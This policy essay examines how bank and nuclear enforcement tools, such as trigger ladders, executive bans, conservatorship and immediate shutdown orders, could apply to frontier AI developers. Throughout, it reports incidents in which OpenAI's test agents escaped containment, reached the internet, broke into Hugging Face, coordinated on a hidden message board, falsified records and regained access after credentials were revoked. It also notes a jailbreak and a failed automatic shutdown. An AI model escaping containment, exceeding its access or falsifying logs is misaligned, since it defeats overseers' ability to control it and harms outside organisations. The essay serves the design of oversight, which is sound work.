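Bad loans would have been an earlier warning. At the start of 2007, overdue loans and repossessed property made up 1.3% of assets at banks that later failed and 0.6% at comparable healthy ones. Of 252 failed banks, 82.5% had been on a supervisory watch list in the two years before they failed. But of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half had faced no enforcement action until the last 180 days before failure. GAO recommended that regulators consider adding triggers based on measures other than capital. The regulators considered the idea but did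 not adopt it, according to regreport.info's *Regulators, with prior knowledge of issues at failed banks, missed early opportunities* (2023).

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups and their investors, grew from $71 billion in assets in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021. It put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Accounting rules let the bank leave most of these losses out of its capital as long as it intended to hold the bonds until they matured. The Federal Reserve found that the bank's core capital consistently exceeded the required minimum plus an additional buffer from 2017 to 2022.

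The bank ended 2022 with 31 supervisory findings still open, out of 54 that the Federal Reserve had issued since 2019. Fed officials told GAO that this was about three times the average for its group of large banks. Examiners had spotted weaknesses in how the bank managed interest rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but did not issue a formal finding about them until November 2022. They had started an informal enforcement action in July 2022 and were still working on it when the bank failed.

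On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed to raise capital. About 94% of its deposits were above the limit for federal insurance, so its customers had good reason to withdraw their money quickly. According to the Fed inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), customers asked to withdraw about $42 billion the next day, a quarter of all deposits. On 10 March they requested another $100 billion, and California's bank regulator closed the bank. Prompt corrective action had never applied to it. By May 2023 the FDIC estimated the cost to the insurance fund at $16.1 billion.

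Other triggers could have caught the problem. Silicon Valley Bank's assets grew by 198% from 2019 to 2021. Assets at Signature Bank, which failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank, grew by 134%. Median growth at 19 similar banks was 33%, according to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024). A trigger that combined rapid growth with a high share of uninsured deposits would have identified both banks in 2021. Such a combination is easier to choose in hindsight, however, and GAO's comparison does not show how many healthy banks the same trigger would have flagged in other years.

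Fed officials defended the existing approach, telling GAO that more specific criteria could leave examiners little room for judgment when new risks emerge. This defense would be more persuasive if supervisors had used the discretion they already had. *Key Takeaways*, from the Federal Reserve's own review of the failure, calls the supervision of the bank "too deliberative" and describes staff who kept gathering evidence and seeking consensus.

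GAO has asked Congress to require triggers based on measures other than capital, but Congress had not acted by February 2026. In 2010, Congress had already told the Fed to write a rule that included such early-warning measures for large bank holding companies. The Fed proposed one in 2012 but never finished it. *Bank Supervision* (2024), another GAO report, records the Fed's answer that its other rules achieve most of what Congress wanted. So a law that only tells an agency to write triggers may not produce any.

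### Credit Suisse

Switzerland's financial regulator, FINMA, had a different problem with Credit Suisse, which collapsed nine days after Silicon Valley Bank. In its own account from December 2023, FINMA counted 108 on-site reviews of the bank from 2018 to 2022. These led to 382 demands for improvement, 113 of which concerned high or critical risks. FINMA had also completed 11 enforcement proceedings against the bank over roughly a decade.

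FINMA never used its strongest power, withdrawing the bank's licence. That would have meant liquidating a bank of global importance, so the bank's managers had little reason to expect it. FINMA also had no power to fine the bank, which left it few options between demanding improvement again and closing the bank. A ladder of interventions needs intermediate measures that officials would be willing to use.

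A capital trigger would not have filled this gap. At the end of 2022 Credit Suisse reported a common equity tier 1 ratio of 14.1%, well above its requirement, even though customers had already withdrawn huge sums. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry later criticised FINMA for relief it had granted in 2017, which made the parent bank's capital look stronger than it was. A fixed threshold would not have prevented this, because FINMA used its discretion to change how it measured capital.

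### The nuclear Action Matrix

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used a ladder based on safety performance since 2000. Operators report figures such as the number of unplanned reactor shutdowns, and inspectors report what they find at the plant. The NRC gives each figure and finding a colour. For unplanned shutdowns, up to three per 7,000 hours of operation is green, more than three is white, more than six is yellow and more than 25 is red. For many inspection findings, the colour depends on how much the problem increased the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. An increase of less than one in a million is green, and more than one in ten thousand is red.

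The colours determine the plant's column in a table called the Action Matrix. A plant with only green inputs gets routine inspections. One or two white inputs lead to an extra inspection of what went wrong and how the operator fixed it. One yellow input, or several white ones in the same area of safety, leads to a broader inspection and a meeting with senior NRC staff. One red input, or serious problems in several areas, leads to a long inspection of the whole plant, including its management. A plant in the last column is not allowed to operate, and the NRC issues an order to shut it down or to change or revoke its licence.

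This is a much better model for AI than capital ratios, because the inputs measure danger to the public and profits don't count in an operator's favour. But the steps are not fully automatic. A plant enters the last column when the NRC judges, rather than calculates from a count of colours, that it has lost confidence that the operator can or will run the plant safely. Senior officials can also depart from the matrix if they record their reasons.

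The ladder has missed serious danger. Performance indicators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had been green before workers discovered, in March 2002, that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin steel lining was left to hold in the high-pressure cooling water.

### A trial ladder for AI developers

The ladder below applies the same idea to a frontier developer's testing and internal use of AI agents. A containment failure means an agent reaches a network, a computer or another agent that is off limits under the test plan. Meeting any one of a level's triggers moves the developer to that level.

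| Level | Trigger | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Routine | None | The developer reports its figures every month, and inspectors check a sample against the logs |
| 2. Warning | A containment failure inside the company; an incident report more than 24 hours late; a safety review 30 days overdue | The developer preserves its logs at once and explains the cause in writing within 14 days |
| 3. Restriction | A second containment failure within 90 days; an agent with unauthorised administrator rights; a second late report within a year | The developer stops that type of test within 24 hours and restarts it only after an outside reviewer has confirmed the repair |
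| 4. Suspension | Unauthorised access to another organisation's systems; falsified logs; a restart without the reviewer's approval | The developer stops all work by agents of similar ability, and starts no larger training run and releases no new model until the regulator accepts a repair plan |
| 5. Last resort | A breach of the suspension; a running model that the developer cannot shut down | Within two days, the regulator halts the dangerous operations, replaces the people in charge or publishes its reasons for doing neither |

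Under this ladder, the forbidden internet access that OpenAI's staff noticed in late May 2026 would have put the company at the warning level and forced it to explain the cause by about 9 June. The alert on 27 June would have triggered the restriction because it was the second containment failure within 90 days. The tests would then have stopped by 28 June, about two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. They could not have restarted on 7 July unless an outside reviewer had approved the repair, and a competent reviewer would probably have asked about the earlier alerts and found the agents' message board.

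This test favours the triggers, because the OpenAI case inspired them. It also assumes that OpenAI's staff would have recognised and reported each event on time. Other dangers need different triggers. For example, the ladder would not have required Anthropic to do anything about the jailbreak of Fable 5, because no agent had escaped. A trigger for products on sale would need some measure of how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can already do, which is what Anthropic and the government disagreed about.

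### Developers' own if-then commitments

Developers have already written triggers for themselves, known as if-then commitments. Typically, a company promises that if a model reaches a specified dangerous ability, the company will have specified safeguards in place or hold the model back. Anthropic published the first major set, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its own commitments in May 2024. The same month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to define what level of risk is unacceptable and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

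These promises have had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold of helping people with basic scientific training to make weapons of mass destruction. However, it had weakened the matching security standard shortly before, so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

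The promises to stop have proved weaker. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to a unilateral pause, arguing that this would help little if less careful rivals carried on.

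Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest asking every developer three questions: who can stop a model, what would trigger the stop, and whether the stop would hold if competitors continued. After Anthropic's change, its own policy no longer guarantees that the stop would hold. The argument for the change is reasonable for a company in a race, but it also shows why an effective trigger has to bind every developer at once. Banks are bound in this way, since a bank that is short of capital cannot redefine "undercapitalized" to keep up with growing competitors.

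California's SB 53 makes these policies somewhat firmer, but large developers can still change the safety frameworks it requires if they publish the new version and explain why. The companies' capability thresholds could also be useful in a public ladder. The experts in GAO's 2011 survey gave their highest ranking to a proposal to build each bank's risk profile into its capital thresholds. Similarly, a containment failure could count one level higher if the agent involved exceeded a set level of hacking ability.

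### Gaming the triggers

Companies can improve a number without reducing the risk it is meant to measure. When Silicon Valley Bank exceeded one of its own limits on interest rate risk in April 2022, it changed its assumptions about how long customers would leave their deposits in place. The new assumptions brought the bank back within the limit without any change to its bonds or depositors, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*. An AI developer could write test plans so loosely that hardly anything counts as a containment failure, or describe a risky test as product development. Unlike banks, AI developers also have agents that may falsify the record themselves, as OpenAI's did.

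A badly designed ladder would also discourage developers from searching for their own incidents. Anthropic found its four cases of unauthorised access only because it searched its old transcripts. Under the trial ladder, that search would have led directly to a suspension, while a developer that never searched would have stayed at the routine level. The regulator should make every developer run the same searches, and should respond more mildly to old incidents that a developer finds and reports itself, unless they are still going on.

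### Late indicators and wrong thresholds

Containment failures may be as late a warning sign as bank capital, since the first one anybody notices could be the one that does the damage. Overdue security repairs, unfinished reviews and the share of agents' activity that nobody monitors might give earlier warning. GAO could test its early-warning measures against hundreds of bank failures, but only a handful of serious containment failures at AI developers are public, so nobody can say yet which early signs predict harm.

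The thresholds will be wrong at first, and most alarms may be false. Suppose a developer is dangerous in 5% of the quarters a regulator examines, and a trigger goes off in 80% of those quarters and in 10% of the safe ones. It will go off correctly in 4% of all quarters and wrongly in 9.5%, so about 70% of the alarms will be false. A false alarm does little harm if the response is to preserve logs and write an explanation, but it would be hard to justify stopping a company's main business on the same evidence. The early levels can therefore have sensitive triggers, while the later ones need repeated failures or actual harm.

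Thresholds also go out of date. The capital levels in prompt corrective action did not change between 1992 and GAO's review in 2011. AI models change too quickly for that, so a regulator would need to review its thresholds at least annually. It should not change them during a case, or every developer near a threshold will lobby for a higher one.

### Where the discretion goes

Sceptics can fairly object that triggers still leave room for discretion. Examiners decide whether a bank has recognised its bad loans, FINMA decided what counted as capital, and NRC officials can depart from the Action Matrix. Under the trial ladder, somebody would have to decide whether an agent's access was unauthorised and whether a repair was good enough. A developer would contest those decisions just as it would an order.

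Without a trigger, officials who want to act must first overcome everyone's doubts, as at Silicon Valley Bank. A trigger helps when officials disagree or hesitate, because the measure goes ahead unless an official decides to stop it. Under the 90-day rule, for example, a regulator that wants to keep a critically undercapitalized bank open must write down why, obtain the FDIC's agreement and decide again three months later.

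If a bank failure costs the insurance fund more than $50 million, the law also requires the inspector general of the bank's regulator to examine how the agency supervised the bank. The Fed OIG wrote its report on Silicon Valley Bank under this requirement and found that the Fed had not adapted its supervision as the bank grew. A similar review of the regulator could follow any case in which an AI developer's agents break into another organisation's systems.

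## Removing executives or taking control of the firm

The last level of the trial ladder allows a regulator to replace a developer's leaders. US bank regulators can remove a person from a bank and bar them from the industry, or appoint a conservator to run the whole bank. They can use both powers on solvent banks. But removal can take years if the banker fights it, and Congress designed it to address harm to the bank. The same power applied to AI developers would not cover an executive who sincerely believes in a reckless policy.

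### What a regulator must prove

The removal power is in section 8(e) of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, 12 U.S.C. 1818(e), which appears in the Federal Reserve's *Section 8—Termination of Status as Insured Depository Institution*. The regulator must prove three things about a bank's officer, director or employee:

- **Misconduct.** The person broke a law, a final order or a written agreement with the regulator, took part in an unsafe or unsound practice, or breached a fiduciary duty, meaning the loyalty and care they owe the bank.
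- **Effect.** Because of the misconduct, the bank has suffered or will probably suffer financial loss or other damage, its depositors' interests have been or could be prejudiced, or the person gained from it.
- **Culpability.** The misconduct involved personal dishonesty, or showed wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety or soundness.

The case follows much the same steps as a cease-and-desist case, from a notice of the facts to a hearing and a final order. The order bars the person from every insured bank and credit union and from jobs at the bank regulators. To return, the person needs written consent from the agency that issued the ban and from the new employer's regulator.

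The regulator can also suspend the person as soon as it serves the notice, if it determines this is necessary to protect the bank or its depositors. As with a temporary order, the banker has ten days to ask a federal court for a stay. If suspensions leave a national bank with no directors, the Comptroller of the Currency, who heads the OCC, appoints temporary ones.

A regulator that wants an immediate suspension has to move quickly. In March 1985 FDIC examiners found poor loans at a small bank, and in August the agency suspended a banker it held responsible. District judge Harold Greene (1985), in *[Anonymous] Plaintiff, v. Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, Defendant*, blocked the suspension. He found that the FDIC had not explained why the banker was a threat to the banks where he still worked, and that its delay cast serious doubt on whether the suspension was urgent. Greene also rejected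 a ban covering the whole industry, but Congress later rewrote the law to allow one. His point about delay would still be a problem for an AI regulator that knew about an executive's conduct for months before calling it an emergency.

### The sincere but reckless executive

Suppose a chief executive's engineers warn that AI agents are escaping from a cybersecurity test. The executive keeps the test running, believing that a pause would let a less careful rival get ahead, and openly tells the board and the regulator so. If the regulator tried to remove the executive under a copy of section 8(e), it would probably lose.

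An AI regulator would struggle to show that an executive gained personally from misconduct, because the executive's shares can rise for many reasons. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) had the same difficulty with Claudia Russ Anderson, the senior risk officer for Wells Fargo's branch network during the fake-accounts scandal. Its lawyers argued that her misconduct had raised the value of her shares and let her keep her job. The OCC's *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025) rejected both arguments. Nobody had shown that the unsafe parts of the business, as opposed to its ordinary sales, produced extra profit.

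Loss to the company is easier to show, but usually only after an accident. The OCC counted more than $3 billion in fines and settlements as Wells Fargo's loss, and held that it was enough for Russ Anderson to have caused part of it. An AI regulator could likewise count damages a developer had paid to its victims. Before anyone was hurt, the regulator would have to show that the company would probably lose money. The OCC also took a broad view of harm to depositors, counting their loss of trust in the bank, but even that view would not cover outsiders such as Hugging Face.

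Culpability is the biggest obstacle. Since the executive has not lied, it would have to rest on wilful or continuing disregard for the safety of the institution. According to the case law that the OCC applied, wilful disregard means deliberately exposing the bank to abnormal risk, contrary to prudent practice, and continuing disregard means heedless indifference to the consequences over a period. An executive who endangers everyone else by moving fast, in the belief that the company will otherwise lose to its rivals, is trying to protect the institution.

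The test in an AI law could instead be whether the executive disregarded a serious risk to people outside the company, and sincerity would then be no defence. But officials could end someone's career over an honest disagreement about a technical risk, and careful people might avoid jobs where they could be blamed. Requiring a specific written warning before conduct counts as disregard would reduce that danger, because the executive would know which decision was at issue while there was still time to change it.

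### The Wells Fargo executives

The OCC pursued 11 former Wells Fargo executives over the fake accounts. In January 2020 it charged five of them and announced settlements with three others, including the former chief executive, John Stumpf (OCC, 2020). Eight of the 11 eventually settled without a decision against them, for a total of $43.175 million, and the other three contested the charges.

| Former executive | First sanction imposed or agreed | Final result |
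|---|---|---|
| John Stumpf, chief executive | $17.5 million and a ban, by consent in 2020 | Unchanged |
| Carrie Tolstedt, head of the branch network | $17 million and a ban, by consent in 2023 | Unchanged |
| Claudia Russ Anderson, risk officer | $10 million and a ban, January 2025 | No penalty and no ban, October 2025 |
| David Julian, chief auditor | $7 million, January 2025 | $100,000, April 2025 |
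| Paul McLinko, audit director | $1.5 million, January 2025 | $50,000, April 2025 |

Russ Anderson's case shows how long an executive can contest a ban. Her hearing, which she shared with Julian and McLinko, took 38 days between September 2021 and January 2022. In December 2022 the administrative law judge recommended a ban and a $10 million penalty for her. The three then filed more than 6,000 pages of objections. Michael Hsu, the acting Comptroller, issued his decision in January 2025, five years after the charges. He found that Russ Anderson had misled OCC examiners in 2015, played down the misconduct and failed to challenge the unreasonable sales goals behind it.

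She appealed the next day. Nine months later, with oral argument approaching, the OCC set the decision aside and accepted a consent order in which she admitted nothing. She was 67 and had retired, but if she works at a bank again, she must obey the law and give the bank's chief executive a copy of the order. The settlements with the three who fought brought in $150,000, less than 1% of the $18.5 million the OCC had once sought from them, according to National Mortgage News' *Wells Fargo fully sheds Fed's massive 2018 enforcement order*.

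The OCC maintains that every case was justified. American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0* quotes the retired judge, Christopher McNeil, who guessed that the agency no longer expected appeals courts to support it. The OCC had also just changed leadership. Russ Anderson's lawyers think the case never had merit. No court ruled on it, so the outcome does not show who was right.

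Wells Fargo's corporate insurance helped the executives hold out by paying for their three defences, which probably cost many tens of millions of dollars and possibly more than $100 million. An executive at a wealthy AI developer could expect similar support.

None of these orders removed anybody from Wells Fargo. Stumpf had left in October 2016, and the bank had fired Russ Anderson in February 2017, almost three years before the OCC charged her. Congressional hearings, bad publicity and the bank's own board had already forced the changes at the top. In 2018, the Federal Reserve got four directors to leave as part of the asset cap settlement. Section 8(e) mostly punished people who had already left and kept some of them from coming back.

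### Nuclear bans for deliberate misconduct

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can bar individuals without proving that anyone lost or gained money. It once had to act through their employers, for example by ordering a plant to take someone off licensed work. Its deliberate misconduct rule now applies directly to individuals who deliberately cause a licensed company to violate a rule or order, or who give the NRC information they know is incomplete or inaccurate in a way that matters. Bans can be temporary or permanent, as Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026) notes, and they can take effect before a hearing.

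The NRC used the rule after the near-disaster at Davis-Besse. In autumn 2001 the plant's owner persuaded the NRC to let the reactor run past the end of the year without a special inspection. David Geisen, an engineering manager, told officials that workers had inspected the whole reactor lid. According to the NRC's order in the Federal Register (2006), he knew that acid deposits had hidden part of it. Workers found a hole in the lid in March 2002, but the NRC did not impose its five-year ban on Geisen until January 2006. He contested it and was still seeking his legal costs in November 2010.

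A case from Montana is closer to the problem of a controlling founder. Mark Ficek owned and ran Mattingly Testing Services, a small company that used radioactive sources for industrial radiography. After an investigation found nine violations, five of them wilful, he agreed in March 2009 to stay out of licensed work for two years. The company agreed to hire a consultant to review its safety programme.

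Ficek then put himself in charge of the consultant. He did not pass on the order or its deadlines, and did not tell the company's radiation safety officer that he was banned. Employees still came to him for safety advice. The NRC found out after a member of the public came across a radiography device the company had lost. In September 2010 the agency barred Ficek for seven years, effective immediately (NRC, *In the Matter of Mark M. Ficek*, 2010). The same day, it revoked the company's licence and made the company transfer its radioactive material to other licensed users (NRC, 2010). A settlement ended the legal challenge to both orders in February 2011.

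Immediate bans do not always survive review. In 2020 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) barred Joseph Shea, an executive at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, over the firing of an employee who had raised concerns. A panel of administrative judges voted 2–1 to suspend the ban's immediate effect, according to *Nuclear Employer Alert*. Pillsbury's *NRC Rescinds Entire Enforcement Action Against TVA* (2021) reports that the agency later dropped its entire related case against the company.

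The nuclear rule would also not cover the sincere executive at first, since a person who tells the truth and breaks no rule has committed no deliberate misconduct. But it would apply once the regulator has ordered the test to end, because an executive who knowingly continues the test is deliberately violating an order, whatever the motive. A regulator that could both issue such orders and enforce this rule would not need to prove what the executive thought about the risk.

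### Named responsibility in the UK

British bank regulators can act against a manager who was merely careless. Since 2016 they have had to approve the people who take the most senior jobs at banks, each of whom has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can fine that manager for failing to take the steps a reasonable person in the job would have taken. They have to prove the failure, but not dishonesty, personal gain or a loss to the bank. They can also ban anyone who is not fit and proper for the work.

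In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many could not get into their accounts. Five years later the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the UK's two main financial regulators, fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 after finding that he had not done enough to check that the supplier running the new system was ready. Nobody accused him of lying or of profiting from the failure.

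That is much closer to what went wrong at OpenAI, where on-call staff let the cybersecurity test continue. Under a similar regime, one named executive would have been responsible for containment, and a regulator could have asked whether that executive had set up a way for staff to refer such decisions to someone senior. Still, a modest fine after five years would do little to deter someone with a large stake in an AI company. The regime also depends on the company breaking a rule, so an AI version would need containment rules first.

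### Founders, successors and lost knowledge

A founder who is removed from their job keeps their shares. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold just over half the votes on general shareholder matters through a jointly owned company, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a majority of the votes at Alphabet. A removed founder with enough votes could help choose a loyal successor and continue to direct the company informally, as Ficek did.

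To prevent this, Section 8(e) bars a removed banker from voting for directors or voting other people's shares at a bank. For an AI developer, the ban would also have to cover votes held through trusts and joint companies. Otherwise, a removed Anthropic founder might keep some influence through the founders' company, whose other six members would be free to vote.

A new chief executive may behave like the old one, because they have the same rivals and investors and probably similar pay. After Stumpf resigned, Wells Fargo promoted Tim Sloan, who had worked there for almost 30 years. Sloan left in March 2019 after the OCC publicly criticised the bank. It then hired Charlie Scharf from outside, and the Federal Reserve lifted the asset cap more than five years into his tenure. Hiring an outsider may have helped, but by then the bank had also done years of work and added thousands of risk staff.

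Employees can also force a company to reverse a removal. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave, most of them for Microsoft. The company reinstated Altman less than a week after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had voted for it lost their seats. A regulator's order would be harder to reverse than a board's vote, but it would not stop engineers from resigning.

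Removing an executive can also make a company less safe for a while, because the person who ran a failing containment system may be the only one who knows its weak points. A regulator could require a removed executive to hand over records and answer questions for some months while forbidding them to give instructions. In light of Ficek, the regulator should conduct this handover in meetings that an inspector attends, and tell the staff about the ban.

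Removal is therefore most likely to change a company's conduct when the executive is the main cause of it, for instance by hiding incidents or ignoring orders. If the cause is a race with competitors, an order against the practice will probably achieve more, and removing the chief executive without such an order may change little. Fear of a ban might still make other executives more careful. The Wells Fargo cases modestly support this. Stumpf and Tolstedt lost a lot of money and their careers in banking, but executives who contested their cases to the end fared far better.

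### Taking over a bank because of its conduct

If the whole leadership is the problem, the regulator can take over the firm. A bank conservator takes on the powers of the shareholders, directors and officers, so a controlling founder's votes have no effect during the conservatorship.

The grounds for appointing a conservator or a receiver are in 12 U.S.C. 1821(c)(5). Several concern insolvency or lack of capital, but a regulator can also act if a bank:

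- conceals its records or assets, or refuses to let examiners inspect them
- wilfully violates a cease-and-desist order that has become final
- has lost substantial assets or earnings through a legal violation or an unsafe practice
- is in an unsafe or unsound condition to do business
- follows an unsafe practice that is likely to weaken it or seriously prejudice its depositors
- is guilty of certain money-laundering crimes
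- consents, through its board or shareholders

Concealment and defiance of an order are the grounds that would suit an AI law best, because neither depends on the company's finances. A developer that hides the logs of an escaped agent, or continues a banned test, has shown that ordinary supervision no longer works. But the defiance ground covers only final orders. The most important order against an AI developer would often be temporary, so an AI law should cover temporary orders too.

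The regulator can appoint a conservator before any hearing, and the bank can then challenge the appointment in court. In February 1990 regulators took over Franklin Savings, a Kansas association, because they considered its condition unsafe. Its owners insisted that it was solvent and well run. A district judge agreed and ordered the conservator out, but an appeals court reversed that decision in 1991. Even in this case, the dispute was largely over whether Franklin's accounts hid huge losses. A takeover of a bank whose finances nobody doubted would be much harder to defend in court.

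### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from lenders and guarantee payments to investors. In July 2008 Congress gave their new regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, a list of grounds for conservatorship much like the one for banks. In August the agency still classified both companies as adequately capitalized, based on their June figures, but it took them over on 6 September.

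Both boards consented, and consent was one of the legal grounds. But officials had told them the government would act anyway if they refused. The statute also protected directors from shareholder lawsuits if they agreed in good faith. The agency replaced both chief executives, and the Treasury promised up to $100 billion for each company in exchange for senior preferred stock and warrants for 79.9% of the common shares.

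People still argue about whether Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were solvent. Both reported more assets than debts, but Freddie estimated that, at market values, it already owed more than it owned. The Treasury eventually put in about $187 billion. Some shareholders contend that many of the losses were accounting charges, which the companies partly reversed when they returned to profit. The government's defenders answer that private investors would not have supplied the capital in September 2008, and that a collapse would have stopped much of the country's mortgage lending.

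This makes the case a weak precedent for taking over a financially healthy AI developer. The law did not require insolvency, but the companies depended on nervous lenders, and the Treasury was offering to keep them in business. Anthropic's directors would have far less reason to consent. The takeover was also meant to be temporary, yet both companies were still in conservatorship 17 years later.

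### Special administration of a water company

English law allows the takeover of a solvent water company that seriously breaches its duties. Under the Water Industry Act 1991, a minister, or the regulator Ofwat with the minister's consent, can ask the High Court to put a water company into special administration. The grounds include insolvency and breach of an enforcement order or a principal duty, such as the duty to maintain an efficient water supply or to drain the company's area properly. The breach must be so serious that the company should no longer hold its licence.

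The court appoints an administrator who keeps the water running and prepares to transfer the business to a new company. The administrator must also protect the interests of creditors and shareholders, so the owners do not simply lose the value of what the company owns. A judge must approve the takeover at the start, which gives it a stronger legal basis than a regulator's decision alone.

However, no government had used special administration against a water company on any ground by the end of 2025. Southern Water kept its licence even after a court fined it £90 million in 2021 for thousands of illegal sewage discharges over several years. Ministers have good reasons to hesitate, because they would become responsible for the service and might have to lend the company money. Officials would probably be similarly reluctant to use such a power against an AI developer. AI developers also have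 no licence and no statutory duty to the public comparable to a water company's, so Congress would have to create both.

Selling the business would also be harder than selling a utility, whose pipes another investor can take over. The most likely buyers of a frontier developer are its competitors. A sale to one of them would give a single company two sets of advanced models, and that company might have the same incentive to cut corners.

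### The first days of an AI conservatorship

A conservator can take over a bank during the weekend, before customers return. But an AI developer's models run continuously, and someone with the right password could copy or delete the weights within hours, so the conservator would need to take control almost at once.

| What to control | First step | What is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Find every copy and take over the keys that unlock it | Saved versions from unfinished training runs, and copies on cloud partners' servers |
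| Computing accounts | Stop new training and dangerous tests, and leave safe customer services running | Accounts in the names of subsidiaries and contractors |
| Credentials | Copy the logs to storage that no one inside can edit, then replace administrator passwords and keys | Credentials that AI agents hold, and accounts they created for themselves |
| Key staff | Identify the people who can shut down models and repair containment, and pay them to stay | Employees who still take instructions from the removed executives |

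The order of these steps matters because a conservator who changed the passwords before copying the logs might lose the evidence of how the agents had got in. Revoking the agents' credentials may not keep them out, either. OpenAI did this in July, and its agents were soon back on the internet. Switching everything off would be simpler, but it could cut off hospitals or security teams that depend on a harmless product.

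No US agency could take control of an AI developer today. The FDIC has decades of practice taking over banks and usually prepares before it arrives. An AI regulator would need a current list of where each developer keeps its weights and who can unlock them, a team of engineers ready to start on the evening of the takeover, and agreements with the cloud companies that host the models. Inspectors would have to collect most of the information about the weights in advance, because a hostile board would not volunteer it.

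The government might also misuse its control of the company. A conservator of Anthropic would control Mythos 5, and intelligence agencies would be interested in its hacking abilities. A law could forbid the government from using the models for anything beyond keeping the company running safely, and let outside inspectors check the access records. It could also end the conservator's appointment after six months unless a court renewed it, so that an emergency takeover did not last as long as the one at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

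## Halting operations at once: the nuclear shutdown order

Replacing a developer's leaders takes days at best, but an official may need to stop a dangerous activity the same afternoon. Under US nuclear law, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can order an operator to shut down a reactor immediately, before holding a hearing. In 1987 the NRC used this power against a profitable utility whose operators were sleeping on duty. In 2001 its staff drafted a similar order for the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio but never issued it, and the reactor ran for almost seven more weeks with a hole in its lid.

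A shutdown order is useful only if the company can stop. In September 2026 an automatic shutdown at OpenAI failed, and a training run continued for two and a half hours after staff saw the alert.

### An order that binds before the hearing

Under the Atomic Energy Act, nobody may run a commercial reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Act lets the Commission issue orders to protect health and minimise danger to life or property. The Commission can also revoke a licence if it learns of conditions that would have justified refusing it. The five commissioners have delegated most of this work, so a shutdown order is usually signed by the executive director for operations, who heads the staff, or by the director of an office such as enforcement.

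The procedure is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 2.202 Orders*. The NRC must cite either violations or "potentially hazardous conditions" in an order, so it can issue one to an operator that has broken no rule. The recipient normally has 20 days to answer under oath and demand a hearing, and can challenge the order before it takes effect. But the NRC can make the order take effect immediately if it finds that public health, safety or interest requires this, or that a violation was wilful. It must give its reasons in the order.

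The recipient can then ask the official presiding over the case to set aside the immediate effect, on the ground that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". The NRC's staff must respond within five days. The official may hear witnesses, but neither side can use subpoenas or demand the other's documents at this stage. The recipient must produce evidence first, but the staff must ultimately persuade the official that it had adequate evidence. The NRC (2015) confirmed this division when it amended the rule. Evidence is adequate if reasonably trustworthy facts would lead a cautious person to believe the charges, which is close to the standard American police must meet to make an arrest.

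The presiding officer cannot suspend the order while considering the challenge, and even if the recipient wins, the order stays in force until the commissioners decide otherwise. A bank that receives a temporary order can ask a federal judge for relief within ten days, whereas a nuclear operator has to start with the agency that issued the order. When the NRC designed this procedure, it argued that an accelerated hearing properly balanced the operator's interests against the government's. Challenges sometimes succeed. Joseph Shea, the Tennessee Valley Authority executive, won his, although the NRC staff had justified the immediate ban by citing the deliberate nature of his actions and his "very broad sphere of influence".

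The licence makes a shutdown order much easier to enforce. An operator that ignores a suspension is running a reactor without a licence, which is a crime, and the inspectors at the plant can see whether the reactor is on. An AI developer in the United States needs no licence to train or run models, so a regulator has no licence to suspend. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) found no American law written for AI that gives anyone the power to halt a running system. The Commerce Department got around this in June 2026 by imposing a licence requirement on Anthropic and then withholding the licence. That worked for access by foreigners because export law allows such a requirement, but no existing law would let an official do the same for a training run in California.

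### Peach Bottom: a shutdown over conduct

Philadelphia Electric ran two reactors at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania and owned them jointly with three other utilities. In late March 1987 the NRC heard that operators were sleeping in the control room. Its staff investigated for about a week and concluded that operators and their supervisors had periodically slept or otherwise neglected their duties for at least five months, particularly on the night shift. The shift supervisors either knew or should have known.

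On 31 March the NRC ordered the company to shut down Unit 3 immediately. Unit 2 was already closed for refuelling and had to stay closed. The NRC had decided that it could not rely on the people running the plant to respond if something went wrong. It had already criticised the plant's management for poor performance. There had been no accident, and the order did not depend on any equipment fault.

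Philadelphia Electric was solvent and profitable, and it continued to pay dividends during the shutdown. The closure was still expensive because the plant's owners had to get their electricity elsewhere. The other three owners sued, and Philadelphia Electric eventually paid about $131 million to settle. That was roughly a hundred times the $1.25 million the NRC fined the company in 1988, a record at the time. The NRC also fined more than 30 operators up to $1,000 each.

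The NRC found the company's first recovery plan inadequate because it concentrated on the control room staff and did not deal with the managers above them. In January 1988 the head of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own safety body, told the company's board that the plant was an embarrassment to the industry and the nation. Within months the president had resigned and the chairman had announced his retirement. The company hired a new head of nuclear operations from outside, put engineers in charge of the shifts and retrained the operators.

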